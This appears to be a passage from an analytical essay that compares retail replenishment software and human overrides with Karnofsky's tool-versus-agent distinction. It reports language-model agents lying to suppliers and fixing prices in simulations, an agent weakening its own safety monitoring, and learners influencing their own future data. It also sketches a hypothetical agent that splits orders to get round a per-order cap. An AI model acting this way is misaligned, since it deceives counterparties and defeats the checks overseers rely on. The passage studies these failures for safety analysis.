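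Some planners acquire more than they seem to need, including the policy that Andaz and colleagues trained on short deliveries and an order-up-to rule when deliveries slow down. This behavior has a limit, although it could look like hoarding to a supplier. If the beer retailer's lead time returned from six weeks to four, its target would fall from 48 cases to 32 and the program would run down the extra stock. A system that acquired resources because they help with almost anything would not have this reason to give them up.

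Solvers also push plans up to the limits people set. If the objective rewards flying hours, the cheapest roster will often use every hour the law allows. This can defeat the purpose of a limit without breaking it, but the solver doesn't search for ways to change or evade the limit. Some of the learners that Krueger and colleagues tested came a little closer to doing that, because they influenced later rounds even though their training scored only the current one.

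The clearest support for the agent view comes from the language models that lied to suppliers and fixed prices in simulated shops. Their behavior fits the argument that deception may be useful to a system that is told to maximize something and has the power to act. It doesn't refute the claim about tools, because these models sent their own emails and placed their own orders, which made them agents in Karnofsky's sense.

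### When managers overrule the software

If a person's approval makes software safer, shops where staff can change the software's orders should do better than shops where they can't. Researchers have measured this several times, mostly by looking at sales, stock and profit.

Staff sometimes know about costs and benefits that the software doesn't include. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues examined orders for 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. They appeared to account for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the software had left out.

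The researchers then built a rule that imitated the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, while goods stayed in stock for about as long. In this case, human judgment was useful mostly because it revealed what was missing from the objective, and software could use that knowledge once someone had added it. The study did not randomly assign managers to follow or change the orders, so the evidence that they improved on the software is less direct than evidence from an experiment.

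In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha describe such an experiment, which they ran at an American car parts retailer. The software flagged products that stores should stop carrying, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. For 12 months, a random selection of stores followed the software on more than 30,000 products, while other stores followed the buyers. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

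The buyers did better on new products, where their decisions raised profitability by more than 23%. New parts have no sales history for software to use, but buyers can ask suppliers, who already sell to car dealers, how a part is doing. Most of the parts were older, so losses on them outweighed the gains. Buyers in this experiment could override the software only by keeping products it had marked for removal, and the result might differ for decisions about how much to order.

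People can also bring back an error that the software has removed. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä studied fresh food orders at a European supermarket chain. Modern ordering software can estimate the sales a shop lost when a product ran out. Staff who look only at recorded sales may then think the proposed order is too large and cut it, much as the cherry software did. In the chain's records, staff cut about 21% of proposed orders when the product had run out in the past week, and about 15% when it had not.

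In a later set of 3,901 proposals from two more stores, staff made 842 cuts. The product then ran out after 40% of the cuts that followed a recent stockout, compared with 14% of the other cuts. Products that have just run out may be harder to keep in stock anyway, so the gap may overstate the effect of the mistake. Cuts after a stockout were still especially risky in a statistical model that allowed for other influences. Özdemir and Tenhiälä estimated that blocking only those cuts would have prevented a third of the stockouts that followed cuts, with a benefit about four times its cost.

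Staff elsewhere make the opposite mistake. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* reports that grocery managers override the software to avoid empty shelves, which limits how much food waste it can prevent.

Limiting how many changes workers can make to an automated plan may work better than banning changes. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, randomly assigned 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine company to one of three rules for changing the software's restocking plan: no changes, unlimited changes, or reductions in the quantities of at most two products per machine. Compared with no changes, unlimited changes cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. The two-product limit cut stock by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers chose more carefully which products to reduce.

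Lower stock might hurt sales even before a product runs out. In *AutoVend*'s simulator, fuller machines attract more customers, and a product with fewer than five units on display becomes proportionally less attractive. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, limited changes helped most for experienced workers and for products in their growth stage, where the car-parts buyers had also done well.

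These studies are evidence against the idea that people generally defer to software. The car-parts buyers rejected most of the software's advice. Their overrides did more harm than good, as Gwern feared, but there was no sign that automation had eroded their skills. People may defer more often when the volume of decisions is greater or the calculation is harder to follow. Amazon's staff, for example, seldom used their power to override the software.

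The studies also measure everyday performance, while the case for human approval often rests on rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe an error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who saw those prices would have stopped them. Suppose poor overrides cost a retailer $1 million a year, and its software makes a $30 million mistake once in ten years. Human review then pays for itself if staff catch more than a third of such mistakes. An automatic rule that blocks any price below cost might catch most of them for less, but it would miss the kinds of mistake that nobody had anticipated.

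### Whether these planners are too weak to count

A defender of the agent view can fairly object that ordering software could never have resisted anyone, because it does not represent its operators and cannot prevent them from changing its code. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that very capable planners will resist being switched off. An order-up-to rule would stop when told to whether or not such planners would resist, so seeing it stop should leave the estimate at 50%.

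This objection succeeds against anyone who cites Tesco or Southwest as proof that advanced AI will be safe, but it does not affect the evidence about how systems fail together. Amplified orders, late plans and backlogs arose in systems with almost no intelligence, and a more capable planner would still face delivery times and other planners' decisions. Greater capability might help it anticipate these problems, but it could also lead companies to connect more systems and remove more slack. The cases don't show which effect would be larger.

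Weak planners are also useful for comparison. The tomato rule can keep ordering too much after managers try to correct it, so the same behaviour in a capable AI system would not by itself show that the system was resisting. Investigators would have to change the instruction itself, or the effects of the orders, and see whether the behaviour continued.

Evidence about more capable systems is starting to appear, though much of it comes from simulations. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) describes vending machine simulators and a real café and shop with AI managers as some of the best attempts to measure how models handle messy work. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described a case in which an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken its own safety monitoring. No ordering rule or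 crew solver in the documented failures did anything similar.

### Acting on a plan and adapting to its effects

Karnofsky's distinction has a deeper problem, because it depends only on who carries out the plan. Kenton and colleagues' test of counterfactual adaptation examines a separate property, whether the system adapts to what its plans achieve. The two properties can occur in any combination.

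| | Policy stays fixed | Policy adapts |
|---|---|---|
| A person carries out the plan | An order-up-to rule whose proposals a buyer places | A retraining forecaster whose orders a manager approves |
| Software carries out the plan | An order-up-to rule that sends its own orders | A language-model agent that runs a shop |

The retraining forecaster is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but requiring the manager's approval may not change the outcome. If the cherry shop's manager accepts every proposal, the stock falls from 10 kilos toward 8, just as it would under full automation. A tool may treat its data as fixed during one calculation, as Karnofsky said, but the next day's data include the results of its advice. Repeated advice therefore creates a feedback loop that includes the person who follows it.

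Karnofsky could reply that the forecaster still has no reason to mislead anyone, since its calculation does not reward influencing tomorrow's data. That is true of ordinary retraining, but less certain when developers keep the best-scoring of many programs, because that selection can favour programs with harmful effects even if each program's instructions are harmless.

The distinction is still useful for deciding how to control a system. If a person carries out the plan, they can stop a bad order before it reaches the supplier. If the system adapts, a safeguard may not work for as long. Suppose a warehouse manager caps every order at 150 cases. A system with a fixed rule to order 200 will order 150, and the warehouse will run short. A language-model agent told to keep the shelves full might send two orders of 100 to different suppliers, and a manager who checked each order against the cap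 would approve both.
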